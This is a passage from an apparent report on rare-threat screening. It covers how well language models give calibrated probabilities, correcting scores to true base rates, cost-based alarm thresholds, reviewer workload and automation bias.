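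Training can also repair some of the damage that reasoning does to token probabilities. Jang and colleagues trained a language model to write one argument for survival and another for death, then answer without first stating a verdict. Across five medical benchmarks, this cut average calibration error by 83% compared with the strongest earlier method based on a language model. The training relied on records of which patients had died or fallen ill, and nobody has a comparable number of records on attackers.

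### Good ranking and poor calibration

Cruz and colleagues compared untrained scores with real outcomes. They turned 160,000 records from the 2018 census survey into short descriptions of ten facts each and asked 17 models whether each person earned more than $50,000. People with the same ten facts earn different amounts, so even a perfect model could give only a probability, as in threat assessment.

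To measure calibration error, they sorted people into ten bands by score and averaged the gap between the scores in each band and the actual share of high earners, giving more weight to bands with more people. Some of the results:

| Model | Error, multiple choice | AUC, multiple choice | Error, stated number | AUC, stated number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 24 points | 0.85 | 5 points | 0.83 |
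| Llama 3 70B, base | 20 points | 0.86 | 27 points | 0.82 |
| Llama 3 70B, instruction-tuned | 27 points | 0.86 | 25 points | 0.84 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, base | 17 points | 0.85 | 13 points | 0.82 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, instruction-tuned | 21 points | 0.85 | 11 points | 0.84 |

With no training on the task, most of the language models ranked cases better than a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, trained on 1.5 million records. Their AUCs were higher than its 0.79. But the logistic regression's calibration error was 3 points, and no language model came near that on the multiple-choice questions.

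The errors depended on how developers had trained the model. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, gave nearly everyone a score close to 50%. Instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow requests and hold conversations, often gave scores near 0% or 100%. The two versions of Llama 3 70B ranked people equally well, but the base version was underconfident by 7 points on average and the tuned version was overconfident by 22. Tuning also made Mixtral 8x7B's scores more extreme, even when the model had only a person's race and place of birth to use.

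If models made the same errors about rare threats, a base model would put half the city under suspicion. The harm from a tuned model would be harder to notice. The model might look well calibrated on average, because scores near 0% are about right for almost everybody, but the police would visit the few harmless people it scored near 100%.

Asking for a number instead of a letter improved the calibration of most tuned models but usually made their rankings slightly worse. On each of Cruz and colleagues' five census tasks, at least one model was very well calibrated, though not always the same one. GPT-4o mini's average error of 5 points is good when 37% of people have the outcome, but when 1 in 100,000 people have it, the same error is 5,000 times the base rate. A model that gave everyone in the city a score of 0% would have an error of only 0.001 points, but it would be useless because it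 would score everyone the same.

Calibration can also differ between groups. At the same true chance of a high income, the tuned versions of Mixtral 8x22B and Yi 34B gave Black people scores averaging 17 and 13 points lower than those of Asian people. No other model had as large a gap. A similar error in a threat score could expose one group to many more police visits than another with the same real risk.

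*Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* extended this work to 316 prediction tasks from 31 datasets, including medical and financial ones. GPT-4o mini had a median AUC of 0.72 and a median calibration error of 24 points, while Llama 3.1 8B had a median AUC of 0.71 and a median calibration error of 17 points. On many tasks, the scores were too high for everyone or too low for everyone. Someone who knew the true base rate could fix most of this error with a single correction.

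In the same study, 19% of the variation in GPT-4o mini's AUC was between datasets and 81% was between tasks within the same dataset. So a model's success at predicting which employees will resign, for example, is little evidence that it can predict which of them will steal. A model's own estimate of how well it would do was also a poor guide to its performance.

### Wrong starting points and wrong updates

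A risk score can be too high because the model starts from too high a base rate, gives the evidence too much weight, or combines the two incorrectly. These faults need different remedies, and several experiments help distinguish them.

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, used coins because the right answer is easy to calculate. They gave small open models unfinished sentences such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on" and read the probabilities of the next token. Every model gave heads a higher probability than tails. When the prompt stated that the coin was biased, the base models still gave heads a probability of about 60% to 80%, almost regardless of the stated bias. The instruction-tuned versions did somewhat better, mainly when the prompt said the coin always landed the same way.

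Showing the models a series of coin flips worked better than describing the bias. Three flips helped noticeably, but even 100 didn't eliminate the error. As flips accumulated, the models updated their probabilities roughly as Bayes' rule requires, but gave recent flips some extra weight. Gupta and colleagues concluded that most of the error came from bad priors rather than bad updating.

A model's prior for violence may also be bad because it comes from text. Journalists write at length about men who posted angry manifestos and then attacked someone, but hardly anybody writes about those who then did nothing. A model trained on this material could easily learn that such posts usually end in violence. This is a guess, since the experiment was about coins, but it would explain a tendency to overestimate risk.

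Models can also badly misjudge evidence. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet a puzzle that psychologists had earlier given to people. A man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. The models estimated the chance that each was the doctor, then estimated it again after being told that one of the two had recently performed surgery. They also estimated what percentages of doctors and of nurses perform surgery.

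The models' final answers were close to what Bayes' rule implied, given their own estimates. But in 99% to 100% of trials they estimated that exactly 0% of nurses perform surgery. That makes the likelihood ratio infinite, so the implied answer is 100% whatever the prior. The people in the original study thought that a few nurses perform surgery, so the answer implied by their estimates was below 100%.

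Rounding a small probability to zero could be disastrous in threat assessment, though it does little harm in a puzzle about doctors. Suppose 90% of attackers and 0.1% of harmless people write a certain kind of message. The likelihood ratio is 900, so with a base rate of 1 in 100,000, someone who writes such a message has a risk of about 0.9%. If a model rounds the 0.1% down to zero because it assumes harmless people don't write such messages, Bayes' rule gives a risk of 100%, even if the prompt states the base rate and the model does the arithmetic correctly.

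The order of the questions also affected the answer. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet estimated the percentages for doctors and nurses first, its final answer was 100% every time. When it estimated them last, its median answer was 95%.

The "hypocrisy" in the title is that the models then criticized someone for the same kind of reasoning they had just used about pilots and flight attendants. This person had judged that a man who had performed surgery was more likely to be a doctor than a woman who had. The models rated the person as unfair and unintelligent, more harshly than people did. A model that reviews an analyst's work might likewise criticize the analyst for using a base rate, at least if it concerned a social group. This seems less likely with a base rate for a whole city.

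In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked three older models questions with and without a misleading cue. On questions about judgement, the cue shifted the average answer by 2.7 to 7.7 points. These questions test for base-rate neglect together with other errors, such as being swayed by an irrelevant number, so the result doesn't show how much neglect contributed. A shift of a few points would barely matter for a risk of 40%, but it would be thousands of times larger than a risk of 1 in 100,000.

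Prompts meant to reduce these biases made the models slightly less accurate on the same type of question. In later experiments, the "debiasing" prompt warned that "prior examples of similar situations do not reliably predict future performance". For a threat assessor, this comes close to an instruction to ignore the base rate, though it may be good advice for someone who is overgeneralising from a few cases.

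### Does it help to state the base rate?

Current models clearly use a stated base rate when the prompt also supplies the other numbers. Jhang wrote new problems in the classic form, in which the prompt stated a base rate of 1%, 10% or 30% and a test's detection and false alarm rates. With a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 10%, for example, the correct answers for the three base rates are 8.3%, 50% and 79.4%. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were almost perfect. On problems of this kind, current models rarely make the mistake that Kahneman and Tversky's subjects made with the engineers and lawyers.

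Older and smaller models still make large errors when they answer without reasoning and the numbers are embedded in a story. Averaged over several answer scales, GPT-4o mini was off by 16 points and Qwen3-8B by 26. On the ordinary percentage scale, 44% of Qwen3-8B's answers matched a percentage from the story. gpt-oss-120b, which reasons before it answers, was off by less than a tenth of a point.

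The way the prompt asks for the answer also affects accuracy. In a separate test of four models, the average error fell from 5.05 points to 0.76 when the prompt asked them to work through the arithmetic, and rose to 10.51 when it asked for five estimates with weights.

The same idea has some support outside textbook problems. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) compared prompts for predicting real events. A prompt telling the model to start from a base rate and then adjust it was among those that did well enough to enter the second round.

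In a real assessment, however, the model has to estimate for itself how often attackers and harmless people write messages like the one in the file. Suppose the prompt correctly states a base rate of 1 in 100,000, and the model treats a bitter message as 90 times as common among attackers as among harmless people. It will report a risk of about 0.09%. If such messages are really only 3 times as common, the true risk is 0.003%, and the reported risk is 30 times too high. The estimate isn't calibrated, though it is still far closer than that of a model that starts from the wrong base rate and reports 20%.

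With the coins, giving examples worked better than stating the rate, but it is impractical for events this rare. A prompt would need about 100,000 cases to include one attacker at the true rate, and a prompt with five attackers and five harmless people would imply a base rate of 50%.

### No test on outcomes this rare

The experiments all concern events that are very common by the standards of threat assessment. The lowest base rate in Jhang's main test was 1%. The zero-shot prediction study covered far more outcomes than any other, but when it created extra tasks from a dataset's columns, it excluded categories in which more than 99% of people had the same value. It also used at most 1,000 people per dataset, so an outcome that affects 1 in 100,000 people would turn up about once per hundred datasets.

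A search of recent preprints found no test of a current frontier model on human outcomes rarer than 1 in 1,000, though one may exist in a medical journal or inside a company. The newest models can do the arithmetic when a prompt supplies every number, while most of the evidence on real people comes from models at least two years old. Newer models may well be better calibrated on real people too, but to be useful for outcomes as rare as 1 in 100,000, they would have to cut errors from several percentage points to thousandths of a point.

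## Rescaling a score to the true base rate

A classifier trained on an enriched set starts from that set's base rate, so its scores will be far too high for a population in which threats are rare, even if it weighs every piece of evidence correctly.

Bayes' rule supplies the remedy. The odds in the classifier's score are the training set's prior odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio. Dividing by the training odds leaves the likelihood ratio, which can then be combined with the true prior odds:

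corrected odds = odds from the score × (true prior odds / training prior odds)

Suppose a model trained on equal numbers of threats and harmless people gives someone a score of 0.95, and the true base rate is 1 in 10,000.

odds from the score = 0.95 / 0.05 = 19

training prior odds = 1

true prior odds = 1 / 9,999

corrected odds = 19 / 9,999 = 0.0019, or a probability of about 0.19%

This person is 19 times as likely as the average person to be a threat, but the risk is about 1 in 530. The original score would have to be 0.9999 for the corrected risk to reach 50%.

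The corrected risk depends on the training mix as well as the score. If threats had made up 1% of the training data instead of half, the same score of 0.95 would imply a likelihood ratio of 1,881 and a corrected risk of about 16%. An analyst who sees only the score can't tell which correction applies.

### The correction in logistic regression

Enrichment is often the sensible way to collect data, as long as somebody corrects for it afterwards. King and Zeng (2001) made this case for the study of war in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*. Of their 303,814 yearly records of pairs of countries, only 1,042 (0.34%) were of countries at war. They showed that researchers could keep all the wars and a small random sample of the peaceful pairs with little loss of precision, saving up to 99% of the cost of collecting new data. Collecting more than two to five peaceful pairs for each war is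 seldom worth the expense.

Their correction is for logistic regression, which calculates the logarithm of the odds as a constant plus a weighted sum of facts about the case. The researcher fits the model to the enriched data and then subtracts this amount from the constant:

ln[ ((1 − τ) / τ) × (ȳ / (1 − ȳ)) ]

Here τ is the true base rate and ȳ is the share of events in the training data. For a balanced set and a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the amount subtracted from the log odds is ln(9,999), or 9.21. This divides the odds by 9,999, which is the same correction as before.

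The alternative is to weight the cases before fitting, so that each harmless person in the balanced set counts 9,999 times as much as each threat. Weighting can work better when the sample is large and the model has the wrong form, but it uses the data a little less efficiently.

King and Zeng also warn of an error in the opposite direction. Logistic regression tends to underestimate risk when the data contain few events, because a handful of events rarely includes the ones that look most like non-events. Allison (2012) points out in *Logistic Regression for Rare Events* that this bias depends on the number of events, so 20 events in 1,000 cases are a problem but 200 in 10,000 may be fine. In King and Zeng's simplest case, 10 events would make the odds about 5% too low. The bias can be larger in more complicated models, but it is usually negligible compared with the error from leaving a balanced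 set uncorrected, which makes the odds about 10,000 times too high.

*Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) gives the general formula for other classifiers that produce probabilities. The formula multiplies each class's probability by the ratio of that class's new share to its old one, then rescales the results to add up to 1. With two classes this is the odds correction again, but it also works for a model that sorts people into more classes, such as attackers, hoaxers and everyone else.

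### Fitting a curve to known outcomes

The odds correction only makes sense for a score that was a calibrated probability in the training population. It doesn't work for a checklist total, which isn't a probability, or for a chatbot's percentage, because nobody knows what training base rate to correct from. If the prompt stated the true base rate and the model used it, a further correction would count the base rate twice and make the risk estimate far too low.

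For scores like these, developers can fit a curve to cases whose outcomes they know. The simplest common method is Platt scaling, which Platt (1999) developed for support vector machines, a type of classifier whose raw outputs are not probabilities. It converts a score f with an S-shaped curve:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(A·f + B))

The developer chooses A and B to fit the outcomes of people who were not in the training data. If f is the log odds from a balanced set, setting A to −1 and B to 9.21 reproduces the correction for a base rate of 1 in 10,000. A different value of A would also shrink overconfident scores or stretch underconfident ones.

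Platt scaling assumes that an S-shaped curve can correctly convert scores into probabilities. According to *Probability calibration*, in the scikit-learn software library's manual, the method works best when the scores of each class follow a bell curve with the same spread, which may not hold when one class is much rarer than the other.

*Isotonic regression* assumes only that a higher score never means a lower risk. It sorts people by score and merges neighbouring groups whenever the higher-scoring group has the lower observed rate, until the rates never fall as scores rise. This can correct any distortion that keeps people in the right order, but it also fits chance patterns in the data. The scikit-learn manual recommends it when there are more than about 1,000 cases.

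Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005), in *Predicting Good Probabilities With Supervised Learning*, tested both methods on eight problems, fitting each curve to 1,000 cases. Both methods greatly improved the probabilities from boosted decision trees. Neural networks were mostly well calibrated already, and Platt's curve could make their calibration slightly worse because it fitted badly near 0 and 1. The fit near 0 matters most in threat screening, where almost everyone's risk is near 0. The rarest outcome in their tests made up 3% of cases.

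At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 people would usually contain no threats. Developers will therefore probably have to fit the curve on an enriched set too, then apply the odds correction to the result. Platt's method also replaces the outcomes 0 and 1 with less extreme values to avoid overfitting, which can distort risks this small. With one attacker among 10,000 people, this adjustment alone raises the average estimated risk from 1 in 10,000 to about 1.7 in 10,000.

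### Where the correction fails

The odds correction assumes that only the proportions of threats and harmless people differ between training and use. Within each group, the people being assessed must resemble those in the training data. Saerens and colleagues note that this is a natural assumption if developers choose training cases by label alone.

King and Zeng illustrate how easily this goes wrong. Suppose researchers compare liver cancer patients at a local hospital with a random sample of Americans who don't have the disease. The patients have also sought medical care, found the right specialist and taken the right tests, so a model could learn to recognise people who go to the doctor. One solution is to choose the comparison group from people who took the same test and turned out to be healthy, although the results would then apply only to people who take the test.

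A threat model trained on attackers' manifestos and ordinary blog posts has the same flaw. Suppose it gives a text 0.95 because such texts are 19 times as common among attackers as among bloggers. Suppose also that it later screens regulars on an angry political forum, where harmless regulars write such texts ten times as often as bloggers do. The likelihood ratio is then 1.9, so the corrected risk should be 0.019%, but the formula still gives 0.19%. The equivalent of King and Zeng's solution is to train on people who were reported and investigated but then did nothing.

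*Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* proposes a partial remedy. The method treats each class as a mixture of hidden subgroups and uses unlabelled new data to estimate how their proportions have changed. This might help if a service's users came to include many more novelists and fewer teenagers quoting lyrics. The method assumes that only these proportions change, so it wouldn't cover a type of harmless user who was absent from the training data.

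Attackers can also change what they do. Suppose 19% of attackers and 1% of harmless people use a certain phrase. Then attackers learn from the news that companies scan for it, and only 2% of them still use it. The phrase's likelihood ratio falls from 19 to 2, but the classifier still gives the same score, so the corrected risk is now almost ten times too high for people who use the phrase. The attackers who dropped it get lower scores than before. To discover this, developers would need recent cases with known outcomes, and there may be only a few each year.

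The highest scores, which matter most to the police, are also the hardest to correct. If a test set has 500 threats and 500 harmless people, and 100 threats but no harmless people score above 0.99, the false alarm rate could be anywhere up to about 0.6%. The likelihood ratio for such a score could therefore be 33 or 33,000. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the corrected risk would be 0.3% in the first case and 77% in the second. King and Zeng's advice to collect only a few non-events for each event doesn't help, because it relies on the logistic formula holding even for the most extreme cases.

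Isotonic regression would give everyone in that top group a probability of 100%, since all of them were threats. The odds are then infinite, so multiplying them by 1/9,999 changes nothing. A chatbot's answer of "100%" or "0%" can't be corrected this way either.

### When nobody knows the base rate

King and Zeng could take the true rate of war from public lists, but an employer can't count thefts that nobody noticed, and a chatbot company may never learn what most of its users went on to do. The table so gives the corrected risk under three possible base rates, for several scores from a model trained on a balanced set.

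| Original score | Base rate 1 in 1,000 | Base rate 1 in 10,000 | Base rate 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
| 0.95 | 1.9% | 0.19% | 0.019% |
| 0.999 | 50% | 9.1% | 1.0% |
| 0.9999 | 91% | 50% | 9.1% |

When a person's risk is small, a tenfold error in the base rate makes the estimated risk almost exactly ten times too high or too low. The proportional effect is weaker only when the risk is large, as in the bottom row. The error doesn't change how people rank, so it matters only to those who act when the estimated risk reaches a fixed percentage.

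King and Zeng mention a later extension of their work that takes a range for the true rate and returns a range of results. With it, an employer who knew only that the base rate was between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 would report a score of 0.95 as a risk of 0.02% to 1.9%.

It is tempting to estimate the base rate from the system's own flags. Rogan and Gladen, in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and gave an adjustment. In the terms used here:

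base rate = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

The numerator subtracts the flags that would appear even if there were no threats, and the denominator adjusts for the threats that the system misses.

The estimate becomes unstable when the flagged share is close to the false alarm rate, because it then depends on a small difference between two uncertain numbers. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give an example from an East African health survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV. In a separate study, the test had given 1 false alarm among 32 uninfected people, a rate of 3.1%. The adjusted estimate was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points, so the true figure could easily have been close to zero or several times the estimate.

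The same difficulty caused a dispute early in the coronavirus pandemic. Researchers tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, for antibodies, and 50 of them (1.5%) were positive. After adjusting for how the sample differed from the county, they put the true share at 2.5% to 4.2%. But the test had given 2 false alarms among 401 people known to be uninfected, which doesn't rule out a false alarm rate of 1.5%, and at that rate all 50 positives could be false. Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, reanalysed the raw results and got a 95% interval of 0 to 1.8% for the true share. Their method keeps the estimate from going below zero, whereas the simple formula gives a negative estimate whenever the flagged share is lower than the assumed false alarm rate.

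For rare threats the problem is far worse. In the imagined city of one million people with 10 attackers, a model with a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1% flags about 10,009 people. The formula would give an estimate of 122 attackers if a validation study measured the false alarm rate as 0.99%, and minus 102 if it measured 1.01%. Even if both rates were known exactly, chance variation in the number of false alarms would give the estimate a standard error of about 112 attackers.

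Saerens and colleagues developed a method that uses everyone's full score instead of a yes-or-no flag. It starts with the training set's base rate as the estimate for the new population. It corrects all the scores for that rate, averages the corrected scores to get a new estimate, and repeats both steps until the estimate settles.

They tested it on artificial data with a neural network trained on a balanced set. When the true rate was 10%, the method estimated 14.7%, while the yes-or-no approach, with error rates measured on the training data, estimated 18.1%. Correcting the scores with the 14.7% estimate raised the share of correct classifications from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% that correcting with the true rate would have given. But for a threat with a base rate of 1 in 10,000, an error of 4.7 percentage points would be 470 times the base rate.

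Later tests were less favourable. In *A Critical Reassessment of the Saerens-Latinne-Decaestecker Algorithm for Posterior Probability Adjustment* (2021), Esuli, Molinari and Sebastiani found that the method helps only when there are very few classes and the classifier is already calibrated. Otherwise, it can make the probabilities worse. Threat assessment usually has two classes, but language models' risk scores are often badly calibrated.

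The Saerens-Latinne-Decaestecker algorithm can also fail because of how developers choose training examples. Molinari, Esuli and Sebastiani (2022), in *Active learning and the Saerens-Latinne-Decaestecker algorithm*, tested it on classifiers whose training documents had been picked by a model, either as likely to be relevant or as hard to classify. It failed to improve the probabilities because of which documents the model had picked, not how far the proportions had shifted. Threat files probably have a similar bias, since investigators mostly label cases that already looked suspicious.

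### Correcting a reasoning model's verdicts

Bulgakov and Turchin (2026), in *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction*, try to get around the rarity of the event. A small reasoning model reads a case, writes out its reasoning and predicts whether the event will happen. A second, simpler classifier then reads the case and the reasoning and estimates whether the prediction is wrong. If the classifier seems confident enough that it is, the system reverses the prediction. The idea is that right and wrong predictions are more evenly balanced than events and non-events, so the second classifier has an easier task.

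They tested this on three sets of real records:

| Outcome | Cases | Base rate | Precision before | Precision after | Detection rate before | Detection rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund or other payment after a consumer complaint | 9,530 | 21.5% | 31.1% | 31.1% | 39.1% | 39.1% |
| Return to hospital within 30 days | 9,209 | 22.2% | 31.6% | 35.6% | 16.0% | 45.3% |
| Cardiac arrest in hospital | 8,931 | 2.3% | 3.7% | 4.4% | 42.5% | 42.5% |

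The system found nearly three times as many hospital readmissions as the reasoning model alone, and its alarms were more often right. Bulgakov and Turchin calculate that if acting on an alarm cost 2% as much as a readmission and always prevented one, the system would cut the cost of readmissions by 43%, compared with 15% for the reasoning model alone. There was no gain for the complaints.

Cardiac arrest is the closest of the three to a rare threat, but it is still 230 times as common as an event with a base rate of 1 in 10,000. The correction removed about a sixth of the false alarms without missing any more arrests. But the test set contained only about 40 arrests, and the published result is the best of ten settings compared on the same test data, so the true gain may be smaller. None of the records concern violence, theft or anyone's intentions. The system produces a yes or no rather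 than a probability, and Bulgakov and Turchin report no measure of calibration.

In the cardiac arrest test, reversing predictions raised the likelihood ratio of an alarm from about 1.7 to 2.0. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, an alarm with a ratio of 2.0 would still mean a risk of about 0.02%.

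## Choosing the threshold and counting the cost of false alarms

Whether to act on a 1% risk depends on what the action would do to a harmless person and how much harm it would prevent if the threat is real.

Let p be the calibrated probability that someone is a threat, C_fa the cost of a false alarm and C_miss the cost of a missed case. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_fa, since it is a mistake only if the person is harmless. Doing nothing has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Acting is therefore better when

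(1 − p) × C_fa < p × C_miss

which rearranges to

p > C_fa / (C_fa + C_miss)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a more general version that also counts the costs of correct decisions. In the short version, C_fa is the extra harm from acting against a harmless person instead of leaving them alone, and C_miss is the extra harm from leaving a threat alone instead of acting. C_miss equals the full harm of an attack only if acting would certainly prevent it.

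Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, use a medical example to show how the threshold depends on how well a treatment works. Suppose a drug against heart attacks has a 1% chance of causing a side effect that is just as bad. If the drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth, it is worth taking for patients whose risk is 10% or more. If it cuts the risk by a fifth, the threshold falls to 5%.

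### A second look and a police visit

Suppose the people running a screening system decide that missing a serious assault is as bad as 20 needless police visits or 10,000 needless second looks, in which a reviewer quietly reads a file. The threshold is then 1/21, or about 4.8%, for a visit and 1/10,001, or about 0.01%, for a second look. A 1% risk is high enough for a second look but not for a visit.

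If the system flags 10,000 people with a precision of 1%, then 100 are threats and 9,900 are harmless. Taking a second look at all the harmless people does about as much harm in total as one missed assault, which is little harm for a chance to stop 100 assaults. Visiting them all does as much harm as 495 missed assaults.

The cost ratios are invented, and few officials could state their own. It is easier to start with a threshold and work out the ratio it implies. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests*, point out that a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20% considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Likewise, a police chief who sends officers only when the risk is at least 5% is treating a missed attack as 19 times as bad as a needless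 visit. If the chief thinks a missed attack is far worse than that, the threshold is too high.

The rule applies to each person's risk, while precision is an average over everyone flagged. If half of the people flagged have a risk of 10% and the other half a risk of 1%, precision is 5.5%. That is above the threshold for a visit, but visiting the people at 1% is still a mistake because their own risk is below it.

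### Net benefit

Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, turned the same reasoning into a measure of how useful a model is, called net benefit:

net benefit = (true alarms / n) − (false alarms / n) × t / (1 − t)

Here n is the number of people screened and t is the threshold. The fraction t / (1 − t) equals C_fa / C_miss, so multiplying the number of false alarms by it gives the equivalent number of missed cases.

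In the imagined city of one million people, the model flags 9 of the 10 attackers and about 10,000 harmless people. If the attacks are assaults with the costs above, the net benefit per million residents is:

| Action | Nobody | Everyone the model flags | Everyone in the city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second look | 0 | 8 | −90 |
| Police visit | 0 | −491 | about −50,000 |

Using the model to choose whom to look at is as good as finding 8 attackers with no false alarms, but using it to choose whom to visit is much worse than having no model. *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) explains that a model is better than acting on nobody exactly when its precision exceeds the threshold. Precision in the city is 0.09%, which is above the 0.01% threshold for looking and far below the 4.8% threshold for visiting.

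Accuracy, which counts a false alarm and a miss as equally bad, is still a popular measure. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. They found that accuracy was the most common measure of yes-or-no classifiers at two of the conferences.

### Why the rule needs calibration

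The rule compares the score with a ratio of harms, so it fails if the score isn't a probability. In the earlier imagined population of 10,000, the true risk was 0.1% for 9,000 people, 1% for 900 and 5% for 100, and one score overstated every risk tenfold. With a threshold of 4.8%, a calibrated score would send police to the 100 people with a 5% risk. Police would find 5 threats and disturb 95 harmless people. The visits would be just worth making, because 95 needless visits do as much harm as 4.75 missed assaults.

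The overstated score assigns a 10% risk to the 900 people whose risk is 1%, so police visit them too. They find 14 threats but disturb 986 harmless people, and that disturbance does as much harm as 49 missed assaults. Both scores have the same AUC, but the police would do better to ignore the overstated score than to use it with this threshold.

Understating risk causes the opposite error. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg imagine dividing every prediction by ten, so that a doctor tells a man with a 40% risk of aggressive cancer that his risk is 4%, and he refuses a biopsy. A miscalibrated score does harm only when it moves people across the threshold. If the threshold for a quiet second look is 0.01%, the tenfold overstatement would not change who gets one, because all 10,000 people are already above the threshold.

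Errors larger than tenfold occur in practice. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* describes a model that predicts a heart complication of Kawasaki disease, a childhood illness. Its developers had added extra copies or variants of the rare cases to the training data, and the model then predicted a complication rate about 18 times the actual one (an observed-to-predicted ratio of 0.054). Changing the model's constant, much as King and Zeng recommend, corrected the average prediction.

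Developers can also change the threshold instead of the scores. For classifiers that rank cases well but give extreme probabilities, Elkan suggests finding a suitable threshold by experiment. Developers then don't need to state a probability, but they still need outcome data, because choosing the best threshold this way is equivalent to recalibrating the score.

Calibration matters less to a team that can read exactly 30 files a day, because the team only needs the files ranked correctly by risk. If the risk in the 31st file is also above the cost-based threshold, the team is too small to read every file that meets its employer's own standard for review.

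### How much work the alarms create

The number of reviewers needed is the number of alarms a year multiplied by the hours each one takes, divided by the hours one person works in a year. The city's 10,009 alarms a year come to about 27 a day. At half an hour each, they take about 5,000 hours a year, which requires about three full-time reviewers working 1,600 hours each. A chatbot company with 100 million users and the same error rates would need over 300 reviewers. If each case took four hours of enquiries instead of half an hour's reading, the company would need about 2,500.

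Computer security teams already work at this scale. According to *Cutting the Fuse* (2025), a typical large organisation's security centre may receive more than 17,000 alerts a week, over half of them false. Reviewing them all at ten minutes each would occupy about 70 people full time. The share linked to real attacks can be far smaller than these figures suggest, because an alert can correctly flag an unusual event that has nothing to do with an attack. In *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) cite measurements from one centre where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks.

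Analysts cope with frequent false alarms by suppressing whole categories of alert, skimming for the ones marked severe and relying too heavily on the tool's severity score, a pattern known as *alert fatigue*. Axelsson predicted in 2000 that security officers would learn to ignore a system that was usually wrong, and analysts' accounts now support him. However, most of the evidence that their judgement gets worse comes from such accounts, given to researchers and in trade reports, rather than from measured error rates.

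Language models can read some of the alerts, but the savings depend largely on removing the human check. *From Hype to ROI* (Casoria, Araldo and colleagues, 2026) simulated the costs and savings for security centres. With the most accurate models and little uncertainty about their performance, a centre could confidently justify spending about 10% of its operating costs on setting up a model that assisted analysts, and 80% to 90% on one that worked with full autonomy. In threat assessment, managers under the same financial pressure would be tempted to remove the people meant to catch the false alarms.

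### Whether reviewers notice the rare real case

People miss a target more often when it is rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original laboratory experiment, in which misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images containing the target fell from 50% to 1%. If reviewers in the city missed 30% of the attackers in their queue, the system's overall detection rate would fall from 90% to 63%.

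*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People were much less willing to report a target when targets were rare, by 1.8 standard deviations on average, but they could tell targets from other objects about as well. Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, so selective publication may have inflated the average.

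By Bayes' rule, demanding more evidence when targets are rare minimizes the number of mistakes. But it is an error when a miss is thousands of times worse than a false alarm, because reviewers are in effect applying a much higher threshold than the relative harm of the two mistakes justifies.

Threat reviewers may not behave like the people in these experiments, most of whom searched sets of images in which 2% to 5% contained a target. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after each image whether they had been right, and threat reviewers seldom find out. In some experiments where people sorted ambiguous cases without feedback, they shifted the other way, counting milder cases as examples once clear ones became scarce. A reviewer who hasn't seen a real plan for months might start to treat ordinary anger as a threat.

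Professional experience doesn't prevent misses. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for airport baggage screeners, though the rarity of targets may not explain all of those misses. Of seven remedies one team tried, only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection, but they also increased false alarms. A screening team could copy this by adding files from past attackers to the queue and telling reviewers afterwards which files those were. The extra false alarms might be acceptable if the next step is another discreet review.

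Reviewers also tend to accept a machine's advice even when it is wrong, a tendency called *automation bias*. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The first 10 suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the 82% share of correct ratings fell to 46%.

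A reviewer whose queue contains one attacker in 1,100 files probably won't trust the flags much. Automation bias is more likely when the model sounds confident and is usually right, as it would be if it marked nearly every file "no concern". The reviewer could then approve the same verdict on the one dangerous file without reading it properly.

Asking the model to explain its verdicts may not stop reviewers from relying on it too much. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reviews evidence that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. It also describes a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals, in which wrong AI advice made them less accurate than they were with no AI advice. Having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the model's verdict would be a sensible precaution, though each case would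 take longer.

### What false alarms do to people

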